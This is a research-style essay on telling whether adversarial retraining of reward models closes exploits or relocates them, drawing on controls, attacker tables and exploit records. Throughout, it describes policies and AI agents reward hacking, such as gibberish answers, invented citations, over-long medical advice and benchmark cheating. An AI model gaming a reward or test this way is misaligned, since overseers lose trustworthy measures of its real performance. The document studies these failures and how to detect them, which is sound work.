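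These tests used ordinary questions and answers. Training pushes a policy toward answers that its reward model overrates, and if the judges share that mistake, their errors on those answers will be more closely correlated than on an ordinary test. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) added chosen biases to a training judge to see when the policy began to exploit them. A developer could test a panel of judges in a similar way, by planting the same bias in the reward model and in one panel member, then checking whether the other members still detect the exploit.

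### Outside benchmarks and incomplete criteria

A benchmark from outside the project can also expose a gap that the gold score misses. The best recent example is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, in which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. One training judge was weak (GPT-4o-mini) and the other strong (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the gold scores.

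Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three reference judges rejected. With the weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, showed the same difference. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score of the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. HealthBench was not used in the training or the panel, so this result is stronger evidence than agreement from another judge would have been.

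A stronger judge reduced the number of exploits without changing their kinds. The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the stronger one, but both made the same mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, in almost the same proportions. This looks more like a general reduction in errors than a shift to new kinds of exploits.

However, the panel had used the same rubrics as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues next asked the panel to compare the policy trained with the strong judge against the original model, with and without the rubrics. On medical questions, the judges preferred the trained policy for 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original model for 78.4% when they didn't. The same judges did both tests, so a mistake in the judges alone can't explain the reversal.

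The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to correctness checks and things it should avoid. On a seven-point scale, judges without the rubric rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The answers had become much longer and contained more incorrect claims, which supports the verdict reached without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this analysis is correlational and that they ran only one seed per configuration.

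HealthBench has a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76% of its weight on things an answer should contain. It could be used to detect that the weak judge was accepting unmet criteria, but its score under the strong judge rose even though overall quality declined. An outside benchmark's independence therefore depends on its criteria. To evaluate a retrained reward model, a developer should include both tasks with checkable answers and comparisons by judges who do not know what the retraining was meant to improve.

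### Human samples

Human comparisons are the most direct check on a gold model, and a developer does not need them for every answer. Having people compare snapshots of a policy from different points in training shows whether a rising score still corresponds to better answers. When the Anthropic researchers did this, crowdworkers' preferences showed large improvements during RLHF, but these did not match the improvements that the reward models predicted.

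Human samples can also correct the attack success rate measured by a judge. If the judge confirms a share $f$ of attacks and detects a share $c$ of real exploits, then, ignoring false alarms, the true success rate is $f/c$. The correction fails if the developer measures $c$ on the old exploits. By the human verdicts, Llama 405B detected 99% of the attacks on Skywork's model but at most 29% of the gibberish attacks. If the exploits shifted from copying to gibberish, dividing by the old detection rate would leave a measured success rate of 24% at 24%, when the correct estimate is 83%.

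People therefore need to judge answers that the policy or attacker produced after retraining. Some should be chosen at random to estimate how common exploits are. By the rule of three, finding no exploits in 300 random answers would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the exploit rate at about 1%. Others should come from the highest-scoring answers and from those on which the judges disagree, where new exploits are most likely to appear.

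Judge models can reduce the number of human labels needed, but only by a limited amount. Kohli describes a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

Human annotators also share mistakes with the reward models that learn from them. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers on only about 63% of comparisons, and they often preferred answers with web links that did not work. A reward model trained on those preferences could learn to overrate invented links. The same crowdworkers would probably approve of such links in a new sample too, so finding the gap requires someone to open them.

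## Tracking exploits across rounds of retraining

Even a perfectly reliable gold score measures only how good the policy's answers are. In Wolf and colleagues' four rounds, for example, gold scores improved, but the scores don't show whether the remaining overoptimisation came from the original mistakes or from new ones. To find out, a developer has to record the exploits in each round and compare them.

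### What to record

A useful record has one entry for each exploit family, with a few examples and a description precise enough for others to recognise new cases. In every round, the developer records how often the family appears in the policy's answers, how much harm it does, how much search it took to find and how much the reward model overrates answers that use it.

Frequency alone can mislead, as it did in the earlier gibberish example. Harm matters because a retraining round that replaces invented medical advice with too many dashes is a success, even if the number of exploit families stays the same. Tracking the effort needed to find each exploit shows whether those that still work have at least become harder to find.

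Measuring how much exploits are overrated shows partial progress that a count of successful exploits would miss. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* reports such partial progress for written rubrics. When the attacker's exploits were first found, they outscored honest answers by an average of 0.40 on a normalised scale, and each new criterion removed only part of that lead. The repair process accepted 1,451 criteria for 540 exploits, or nearly three per exploit.

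Entries should stay in the record after an exploit disappears, because exploits can return. Baldo and colleagues kept a running list of bad behaviours while they trained their story-writing policy. Excessive length appeared on the list at step 25, dropped off when sampled stories no longer showed it, and reappeared at step 45. Published reward models show a similar pattern across generations. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found newer problems, such as a preference for the style of particular language models.

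### Testing every attacker against every reward model

A developer can see how the rounds relate by saving the attacker from each round and testing it against the reward model from every round. In the invented table below, $r_0$ is the original reward model, $r_1$ is $r_0$ retrained against copied prompts, and $r_2$ is $r_1$ retrained against gibberish. Each attacker has the same number as the reward model it was trained against, and the cells show its success rates.

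| Reward model | $A_0$ (copied prompts) | $A_1$ (gibberish) | $A_2$ (one-line answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_0$ | 90% | 85% | 4% |
| $r_1$ | 3% | 80% | 6% |
| $r_2$ | 35% | 5% | 75% |

The diagonal shows each attacker's success rate against the reward model it trained on. These rates fall only from 90% to 80% to 75%, which suggests that two rounds of retraining achieved very little. A developer who replayed only the latest attack after each round would conclude that retraining had worked, because the first attack's success rate fell from 90% to 3% and the second's from 80% to 5%.

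The gibberish attacker does slightly better against $r_0$ than against $r_1$, so that gap existed before any retraining. The attacker that writes one-line answers succeeds only against $r_2$, so the latest retraining probably created that gap. Copied prompts almost stop working against $r_1$ but succeed 35% of the time against $r_2$, which means the second retraining partly undid the first repair. This can happen when developers train on new exploits without keeping the old ones in the data.

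A high rate in the table proves that the reward model has a gap, but a low rate for an old attacker is only a lower bound on the rate that attacker could reach with further training. In Go, the original ring attacker succeeded against the vision transformer after being trained further.

The table takes little compute to fill in because the developer can save each attacker's answers, judge their quality once and score them with every reward model. Keeping all the attackers is worthwhile, since *FORK* (2026), which tests a safety guardrail in this way, found that the newest attacker was the strongest against only one of five guardrail versions.

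### Scoring new exploits with the old reward model

The same comparison works for a single exploit. After finding an exploit in the retrained reward model, the developer scores it with the previous one. Since the two models may use different scales, the comparison needs a standardised margin:

$$m_t(x,y) = \frac{r_t(x,y) - \bar r_t(x)}{s_t}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward model from round $t$, $\bar r_t(x)$ is its average score for the starting policy's answers to prompt $x$, and $s_t$ is the standard deviation of its scores for ordinary answers.

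Suppose an answer counts as an exploit if its margin is at least 2, and three bad answers each have a margin of 2.5 under the retrained model. Under the old model, the answer with gibberish had a margin of 2.4, the one with an invented citation had 1.2, and the one-line answer had −0.8. The gibberish exploit existed before retraining. The old model slightly overrated the answer with the invented citation, and retraining turned that weakness into an exploit. The old model correctly scored the one-line answer below average, so retraining introduced that mistake.

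The policy's behaviour could not separate these cases, because all three exploits might be absent from its answers before retraining and common afterwards.

A high score from the old model is strong evidence that the gap existed before retraining. A low score is weaker evidence that retraining created the gap, because the attacker tuned the gibberish answer to the new model, and the old model might still overrate a slightly different version. A short search for similar answers that the old model overrates would help determine whether the gap is new.

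Selection also exaggerates the difference. The attacker keeps answers that the new model scores unusually highly, and some of those scores reflect quirks of that model. Any other reward model would tend to score the same answers lower, so the developer also needs to measure the answers' margins under a model from a control retraining.

Researchers who ran checks of this kind on Ziegler and colleagues' classifier and on the Go program found mostly gaps that existed before retraining. Neither experiment involved a reward model, but both suggest that retraining often leaves existing mistakes that later attackers can find.

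### Retraining a reward model for counselling

Baldo and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that record exploits against a preference reward model before and after retraining. Their policy wrote a counsellor's next reply in a conversation with a patient. The reward model was a Bradley–Terry model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and the gold score came from MindEval, a benchmark in which a judge model rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6.

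With the original reward model, the reward score rose throughout 200 training steps, while the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%.

Baldo and colleagues' own remedy, Dynalize, penalises such behaviours during policy training and leaves the reward model unchanged. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's replies and looks for bad behaviours in those that the reward model scored above average for their prompt. It can add one behaviour at a time to a list. A second language model then checks every reply against the list, and each listed behaviour it finds lowers the reply's reward by half a point. In the counselling task, this produced a list of 20 behaviours.

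The researchers then used this list to retrain the reward model. Each new comparison paired a preferred reply that showed none of the listed behaviours with a reply to the same prompt that showed at least one. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples. The reward model's accuracy on its test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%.

The MindEval score of a policy trained on the new reward model again rose and then fell while the reward-model score continued to climb. When Baldo and colleagues ran Dynalize with the new reward model, Dynalize listed 15 behaviours, which they describe as mostly different from the original 20. They conclude that a policy will probably find other ways to exploit a reward model even after developers correct specific biases.

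The experiment shows that one round of targeted retraining did not prevent overoptimisation, even though a third of the new training set addressed known exploits. The reason is less clear, because Baldo and colleagues do not report how often the 20 old behaviours appeared after training on the new reward model, or how the original reward model scored the 15 new ones. With the original reward model, they found that more than 90% of the final policy's replies showed at least one of the 20 behaviours. Repeating that measurement with the new reward model would have shown whether retraining suppressed them.

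The choice of preferred replies may have contributed to the failure. To make sure that these replies were good, the researchers required each one to score above the 75th percentile under the original reward model. But that model also overrated some replies. If it overrated vague, abstract questions and the list didn't mention them, the preferred replies would contain more of these questions than usual, and retraining would teach the new reward model to score them too highly as well. The results don't prove that this happened, but independent judgements of the preferred replies would have removed the risk.

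### Comparing the two lists

How different the new behaviours are depends on what counts as the same behaviour. The table below matches the two lists by their full descriptions. If more than one entry describes a behaviour, the number of entries is in brackets.

| Original reward model | Retrained reward model | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Several questions at once | Several questions at once (2) | Close |
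| A menu of options to choose from | A question with a menu of answers | Close |
| Long restatement of the patient's words (2) | Restatement before a question (2) | Close |
| Unrequested explanation of symptoms or techniques (5) | Over-explained clinical rationale | Close |
| Telling patients what their experience means | Interpretation beyond the patient's words (2) | Loose |
| Elaborate hypothetical questions | Elaborate hypothetical scenarios | Loose |
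| Long, detailed instructions | Detailed, overly directive action plans | Loose |
| No clear counterpart | One-word replies; empty sign-offs; praise for the patient's insight; asking about an exercise too early; abstract questions | None |

Only one title, "Stacked multi-part questions", appears in both lists. If only identical titles count as matches, 14 of the 15 behaviours are new, and the policy seems to have moved to different exploits. If close matches also count, six are old and nine are new, so the exploits still seem mostly different. If loose matches count too, ten are old, which suggests that the repair was incomplete.

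Over-explained rationale is the best candidate for an incomplete repair. Five entries in the original list describe some version of it, so the new training pairs probably contained many examples. Yet it was the first behaviour Dynalize listed with the retrained reward model.

The one-word replies look more like a new gap. Twelve of the 20 original descriptions cite added length as a fault, so retraining may have led the reward model to score shorter replies higher. The new list includes replies such as "Night.", which end a conversation without acknowledging anything the patient shared. This resembles the overcorrection of length bias that Lamparth and colleagues found. Scoring these short replies with the original reward model would show whether they already scored high before retraining.

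The lists would probably have differed somewhat even without retraining. Baldo and colleagues also ran Dynalize with the original reward model in longer conversations, where the policy wrote up to four replies. Of the 13 behaviours this produced, six (46%) closely match the first list by the same standard, compared with 40% after retraining. The six are stacked questions, hedging, recapping, comments on the conversation itself, and two entries for menus of options. The longer conversations also changed the training task, so they are not a clean control, but the comparison shows that a changed list is poor evidence of a changed reward model.

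Dynalize's lists add to the uncertainty because it compares a new behaviour only with those currently on the list, so one that drops off can return under another name. It also misses rare behaviours, because each check covers two replies to each of 16 prompts and accepts a behaviour only if it appears for at least two prompts. A behaviour that occurs at random in one reply in 500 has only about a 7% chance of meeting that condition in at least one of a run's 40 checks. An old exploit missing from the new list may therefore have become rare without disappearing.

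A developer can avoid some of these problems by setting the rules for grouping behaviours before retraining and applying them to both lists at once. Dynalize already uses a language model to reject a proposed behaviour that is a reworded, broader or narrower version of a listed one. The same check could compare lists from different rounds. The developer should also count how often every behaviour on either list appears in each policy's answers, so that the result doesn't depend on how the descriptions are worded.

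### A hundred rounds of patching written rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* provides a much longer record of exploits and repairs. In its experiments, a policy writes strategies for simulated institutions, such as a market for airline tickets, and receives more reward when they get better outcomes under the institution's rules. After each iteration, the system turns successful loopholes into written patches and adds them to the policy's instructions. Strategies that break a patch receive no reward. Because the repairs are written rules, the results don't show how well a reward model would learn them through retraining.

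The table shows the results of 100 iterations in five environments based on real regulations.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Patches in force at the end | Iteration with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Pharmaceutical patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

A cumulative count of loopholes can never fall, so its steady growth doesn't prove that patching failed. The scores are more encouraging for the defender, because in most environments they peaked early and then declined as later loopholes earned less. In the last iteration, the pass rate was zero in four environments and 17% in the airline one. These rates probably come from only six strategies per environment, but they show why a record needs the discovery rate and the harm in each round as well as a running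 total.

The total may also include the same mechanism many times, since later strategies in the patent and credit card environments were adapted versions of the original exploit. These strategies count as new loopholes if exploits are grouped finely, and as failed repairs if they are grouped more coarsely.

People don't always agree on such groupings either. To check the judge model that matched loopholes to patches, two annotators independently decided whether each of 100 strategies exploited the loophole that a given patch was meant to close. They agreed on 83. After a third annotator settled the other 17, the judge model's labels matched the final labels on 93 of the 100.

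The paper also measured how hard each loophole was to close, using a judge model's estimate of the fewest independent patches needed. On average, loopholes from reinforcement learning needed about as many patches as those from an evolutionary search, which combines and rewrites promising strategies without training the model.

A separate test pooled loopholes from all the search methods and patched them over five rounds. Each round's patch closed the most common loophole among the surviving strategies, and the judge model checked which strategies still worked. Strategies from reinforcement learning lasted much longer than the others. Many strategies from the evolutionary search had looked independent but failed together after a few shared patches.

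This suggests grouping exploits by which retraining fixes them instead of by how they read. A developer could retrain separate copies of a reward model, each against one suspected family, and record which other exploits lose their high margins. If training against stacked questions also lowers the scores of option menus, the two probably depend on the same mistake in the reward model. This test would also have separated the different ring attacks in Go.

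A written patch stays in force, so a strategy it actually forbids cannot return, whereas later training can undo an earlier fix to a reward model. But a retrained reward model may generalise from one exploit to similar ones, which a narrowly worded patch cannot do.

Repeated patching can also come close to succeeding. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that finds ways for AI agents to cheat on benchmarks and then patches them. After one patch, the original exploits almost never worked, but some benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench, remained highly vulnerable to others. On four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of patching and renewed attacks removed most of the cheating. The benchmarks that stayed secure had features such as isolated environments and strictly structured outputs. A reward model for open-ended answers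 has to score almost any text, so it probably resembles the benchmarks that were harder to secure.

### Twenty rounds of adversarial data

The longest early experiment with retraining on human attacks gave a more hopeful result. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds on the task of judging whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. This extended the approach of *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), which had used three rounds of 1,000 adversarial examples to improve a classifier of offensive language.

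Crowdworkers wrote sentences about ten fixed paragraphs and earned a bonus whenever a sentence fooled the model but other workers labelled it correctly. Each round produced 550 sentences before the other workers checked them. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on all the sentences so far and gave the updated version to the next round's workers. For comparison, another group attacked a model that never changed, and a third group wrote sentences without seeing any model's predictions.

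The updated model became harder to fool over the 20 rounds, while the workers' success rate against the fixed model stayed roughly constant. Attacks on the updated model are therefore unlikely to have become less successful only because the workers lost interest or skill. A developer retraining a reward model can use the same control by continuing to run new attacks against the original version.

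Wallace and colleagues also tested the models on about 1,000 sentences that experts had written without trying to fool any model. For the first four rounds, models trained on ordinary data did best. By the end, the model trained on adversarial sentences made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, despite training on about 10% fewer verified examples. Researchers who stopped after three rounds might have concluded that adversarial data was worse.

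The improvement carried over to a different language model from the one under attack. Trained on the same sentences, this second model reached 85.8% accuracy with the adversarial data and 83.1% with the ordinary data. The workers' sentences also grew more grammatically complex over the rounds, which is consistent with their moving on to harder cases as easier ones stopped working.

But twenty rounds improved the models only on the ten paragraphs. On two outside test sets, all the final models performed about as well as the model from before the first round. Even on the original paragraphs, the best model from the main experiment reached only 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. A reward model has to handle a far wider range of inputs, and its attackers can choose where in that range to look for mistakes.

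### The chance that the next exploit is new

A developer with a record of exploits will want to know how much is missing from it. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species in a rainforest, and the Good–Turing estimate offers a simple answer. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If a sample contains $n$ exploits, and $f_1$ families appear in it exactly once, the estimated probability that the next exploit comes from an unseen family is

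$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose an attacker finds 200 exploits in a retrained reward model. Of these, 96 contain gibberish, 52 contain invented citations, 31 are one-line answers and 12 have no punctuation. Two other families appear twice each, and five appear once. The estimated chance that the next exploit belongs to a new family is $5/200 = 2.5\%$, so the developer should expect to collect about 40 more exploits before finding one.

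Any of the 200 exploits could have been the last one found. It would have come from a new family only if no other exploit in the sample belonged to its family. This is true of five exploits, so the last one found would have come from a new family in five of the 200 cases.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In one example, a fuzzer ran an image-processing program on about 125 million inputs in a day. Ninety-five paths through the program were each followed by only one input, so the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was about one in 1.3 million.

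Böhme also uses a related formula to estimate how many kinds remain unseen. It adds the number of families that appear exactly twice, $f_2$:

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{199}{200}\cdot\frac{5^2}{2 \times 2} \approx 6.$$

The reward model in the example may thus have about six families that this attacker could still find, beyond the 11 on record.

Both estimates depend on how the developer groups the exploits, so they can change even when the exploits stay the same. If the developer splits the gibberish exploits by language and 20 of the resulting families appear only once, $f_1$ rises from 5 to 25 and the estimated chance of a new family rises to 12.5%. If the five rare exploits turn out to be variants of the larger families, the estimate falls to zero.

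More seriously, the method assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning violates this assumption, because each success changes what it tries next. Suppose the attacker in the example learns that gibberish works best and produces 800 more gibberish exploits. The estimate drops from 2.5% to $5/1{,}000 = 0.5\%$, but only because the attacker has stopped exploring. If retraining then blocks gibberish, the attacker will have to try other exploits, and new families may become much more likely.

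Software testers have the same difficulty with fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs. In Böhme's original experiments, the estimates worked reasonably well for one such fuzzer. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimates systematically and substantially understate the risk when the search adapts. A tester who stops when the estimated risk reaches the target might need to continue for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk does. The paper proposes estimators that account for the adaptation.

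A developer can partly restore the assumption by freezing the attacker, sampling many answers from it and counting only the exploits in that sample. The estimate then applies to that version of the attacker and that reward model, so the count has to start again whenever the reward model changes. Repeating the count at several points in the attacker's training would show whether new families of exploits are becoming more or less likely as it adapts.

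## Evidence that separates closure from relocation

No single test can distinguish closure from every other outcome of retraining. Several tests together nearly can, but only if the developer also runs them on a reward model retrained without adversarial examples.

### What each observation is worth

The table gives rough judgements of how probable each observation is under each of the five outcomes, assuming that every attack worked before retraining.

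| Observation after retraining | Closed | Costlier | Existing gap | New gap | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training attack fails | High | Medium | High | High | High |
| Held-out attacks fail | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Fresh attackers fail, small budget | High | High | Low | Low | High |
| Fresh attackers fail, large budget | High | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Effort rises for one family only | Low | Low | High | High | Medium |
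| Effort rises for every family tested | High | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Gold score holds at equal KL distance | High | Medium | Low | Low | High |
| New families replace the recorded ones | Low | Low | High | High | Low |

An observation helps distinguish closure from relocation only if it is more probable under one than the other. The training attack would be expected to fail in either case, so its failure provides almost no evidence. Failure by fresh attackers with a large budget is much stronger evidence, because it would be surprising unless the gaps were closed or hidden. An increase in the effort needed for a successful attack supports closure only if it occurs for every attack family, since an attacker can switch to whichever family is still easy.

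The columns for an existing gap and a new gap are almost the same, so a developer also needs to score new exploits with the old reward model to tell them apart. The columns for closed and hidden gaps are similar too, because all these tests use the gold score to recognise exploits, and only a more independent gold score can separate the two.

Likelihood ratios show how such evidence combines. Suppose a developer initially thinks a gap is nine times as likely to still exist as to have been closed. The probabilities below are invented.

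| Observation | If closed | If existing gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training attack fails | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Held-out attacks fail | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Fresh attackers fail, large budget | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 |

The odds of closure rise from 1 to 9 to

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1 \times 2 \times 8 = \frac{16}{9},$$

which is a probability of 64% if these are the only two possibilities.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the tests are independent. If the held-out and fresh attackers start from the same language model, both may miss the same exploits. For example, if fresh attackers miss an existing gap 30% of the time after the held-out attacks have failed, instead of 10%, the last ratio drops from 8 to 2.7 and the probability of closure drops to 37%.

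The same results would be very weak evidence against a hidden gap. If the gold model accepts the remaining exploits, fresh attackers might appear to fail 75% of the time, so the ratio in favour of closure would be only about 1.1.

### Control retraining

Retraining changes a reward model even if the new data contain no exploits. A new random seed changes the order of the comparisons and often the initial weights of the scoring layer, and this can change which answers the model overrates. A control retraining on data without exploits measures how much the model changes without them.

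Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task, and their results show how large this effect can be. On human preferences between summaries, their 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed just 57% of the time. With 64 summaries, they agreed 43% of the time.

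Choosing the best of 64 summaries raised the score by 2.21 points under the reward model that made the choice, but by 1.96 under a model fine-tuned with a different seed. A change of seed can therefore lower an exploit's score even if nobody has tried to repair the reward model. The drop may be larger for a trained policy's answers, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made reward models agree less.

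In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds and gave each answer the lowest of its five scores. They saw no overoptimisation when they used this score to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. Many of the exploits must therefore have depended on the seed, because taking the lowest score helps only if at least one model does not overrate the answer.

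Some exploits don't depend on the reward model's random seed. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, summaries grew much longer during training under five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and also under their combined score. A new fine-tuning seed would be unlikely to remove that length bias. If adversarial retraining removes it and a control retraining does not, the adversarial examples are probably the cause.

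Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against the original reward model, 55% against a control and 5% against the adversarially retrained model. The success rate fell by 85 points, but 35 of those points would have disappeared anyway. Lists of exploits should be compared with a control in the same way. Measured by close matches, 40% of the behaviours that Baldo and colleagues found after retraining were already on their original list. If only 45% of a control's behaviours were also on that list, the new list would be weak evidence about the effect of the adversarial examples. If 90% were, there would be strong evidence that the adversarial examples had moved the exploits.

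Changing only the seed is the weakest control, because adversarial retraining also adds data. Much of that data comes from a recent policy, and it can help even if nobody selects it for exploits. A stricter control for the experiment by Baldo and colleagues would add the same number of new pairs from the same prompts and policy. It would still choose the preferred replies by their reward-model scores, but would choose the rejected replies at random. Any remaining difference between adversarial retraining and this control would come from selecting rejected replies by the listed behaviours.

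Controls have overturned plausible conclusions in related work. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) tested whether a policy had learned to rely on a flaw in its training data. The policy's accuracy was 0.021 lower on adversarial problems than on neutralised ones, but a control policy trained on flaw-free data of matched size and difficulty had a gap of 0.027, so the first policy's gap was not evidence that it exploited the flaw.

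*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a control that used random rewards. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. In other model families, random rewards helped little or did harm. A higher benchmark score after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the reward model improved, unless a policy trained with a control reward does worse.

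### Controls in published retraining studies

None of the main experiments on retraining reward models reports a full control. In Bukharin and colleagues' work, the closest is RRM, which adds comparisons with answers to unrelated prompts. But they added at least twice as many pairs for RRM as the original dataset contained, and only about 1,000 for Adv-RM, so the two methods differ in both the amount and the kind of data added.

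In their synthetic experiment, the second reward model is in effect a control retraining of the target, because the two differed only in the order of their training data. Replacing the target with it would have stopped almost all the recorded exploits from working, but a new attack would probably have succeeded.

Tamber and colleagues compared their adversarially trained reward models with a single ordinary one. Their paraphrase-trained model can serve as a rough control, because stronger paraphrase training barely improved robustness. The three editing attacks needed 26–31% more steps against it than against the ordinary model. Part of the 71% increase in steps for the masked-language-model attack after combined training may therefore not come from the adversarial examples. A few ordinary models trained with new seeds would be a better control, since paraphrase training may have a small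 effect of its own.

Baldo and colleagues report neither a seed-only control nor one with an equal amount of ordinary data. Wallace and colleagues came closer to such a control in their work on sentence pairs, because one group of crowdworkers wrote examples without seeing any model's predictions.

### Equal steps are not equal optimisation

A retrained reward model can appear more robust because it moves the policy more slowly. Suppose a policy trained on the original reward model reaches a KL distance of 20 after 300 steps, with a gold score of 0.8, and a distance of 40 after 600 steps, with a gold score of 0.3. A policy trained on the retrained model takes 600 steps to reach a distance of 20, where its gold score is also 0.8. Retraining seems to have added 0.5 to the gold score when the policies are compared at 600 steps, but their scores are the same at a KL distance of 20.

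Policies do train at different speeds under different reward models. Coste and colleagues had to double the number of training steps for their largest reward models because the policies improved more slowly. In the runs by Tamber and colleagues, policies moved less per token under adversarially trained reward models, even though the scores were on a common scale. Moving less can also prevent overoptimisation without any repair to the reward model. Coste and colleagues prevented it with a single reward model by raising the KL penalty coefficient to 0.2, but the policy's final gold score was much lower.

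Comparing gold scores at equal KL distance removes much of this problem, but not all of it. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a snapshot from the middle of training may score lower than another policy at the same distance that trained for longer. They therefore trained separate policies with different penalty coefficients, each for long enough to roughly converge, and compared the final policies.

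Choosing the best of $n$ sampled answers gives a cleaner comparison. The KL distance is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

whichever reward model makes the choice. For $n = 12{,}500$ this is about 8.4. The sampled answers don't depend on the reward model, so a developer can generate them and obtain their gold scores once, then let every reward model choose from the same set. For Coste and colleagues, generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours. The test can find only exploits that the starting policy already writes often enough to appear in the sample.

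The gold score at equal KL distance can also fail to reveal that a reward model has become too conservative. Adv-RM always labels the unusual answer as worse than an ordinary one, so a reward model could learn to give low scores to anything unusual. A policy trained on that reward model would stay close to its starting point and avoid exploits, but it would also avoid good answers it rarely gave before.

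A developer can test whether retraining has harmed the scoring of good but unusual answers by using examples that people have confirmed are good, such as expert answers. If the standardised margins of these answers fall in the adversarially retrained model but not in the controls, the retraining has done some harm. In the synthetic experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, the policy's best gold score rose slightly, which suggests that any such harm was small there.

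### Stopping rules and attacker seeds

A developer who stops retraining the first time the attack fails is more likely to end on an attack that failed by chance. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of failing in each round even though the gaps are still open. Over five rounds, the chance of at least one such failure is $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$. The developer should either fix the number of rounds in advance or test the final model with attackers that played no part in the decision to stop.

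Bukharin and colleagues found that about 1,000 adversarial pairs and two rounds gave the best policies. A developer who chooses settings by comparing policies this way should measure the benefit on new prompts, because the winning settings probably owe part of their lead to luck on the old ones. Tamber and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing their medium training strength based on the loss on a separate set of comparisons, not the attack results.

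Before ten of their training runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded which pattern they expected the policy to exploit first and the range of steps in which this would begin. They named the right pattern in nine runs, and all nine exploits began within the predicted range. Recording the predictions prevented them from explaining away the tenth run.

Their results also show the danger of using too few attackers. On hard problems, they trained policies from three starting points against the judge DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and only one policy exploited it. A developer who had picked just one of those starting points at random would have had a two-in-three chance of concluding that the judge was safe.

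The number of attackers also limits how much a comparison with a control can show. Suppose three attackers all succeed against a control and three others all fail against the adversarially retrained model. If the two models were equally vulnerable and three of the six attackers succeeded, this split would occur by chance one time in 20. With five attackers on each side, a complete split would occur by chance one time in 252. These calculations treat the reward models as fixed, but the results also depend on the seeds used to train those models, so the developer should retrain several models of each kind.

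### A full evaluation

The following design compares one original reward model, five controls and five adversarially retrained models, all with 8 billion parameters. The controls receive the same number of new pairs as the adversarially retrained models. The controls' pairs come from the same prompts and policy but are not selected for exploits.

Three kinds of attacker train against these models:

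- an Adv-RM attacker, which looks for disagreement between two reward models
- an ordinary policy that starts from the model the developer plans to use
- an ordinary policy from another model family, with a few known exploits added to its fine-tuning data.

One attacker of each kind trains against each retrained model, and five of each kind train against the original, for a total of 45 attackers, 15 for each type of reward model. Using two model families matters because, according to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

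The prompts should include hard problems. When Lyu and colleagues trained policies with added exploits, 12 of 21 runs on hard problems led to exploitation, compared with none on easy problems. On a hard problem, an exploit is often the only answer in its group that earns a reward, so training reinforces it more strongly.

The small budget is one standard training run, and the large budget is three times as long. One budget is not enough because a repaired reward may not fail until training has run much longer, as happened with the insulin reward tested by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

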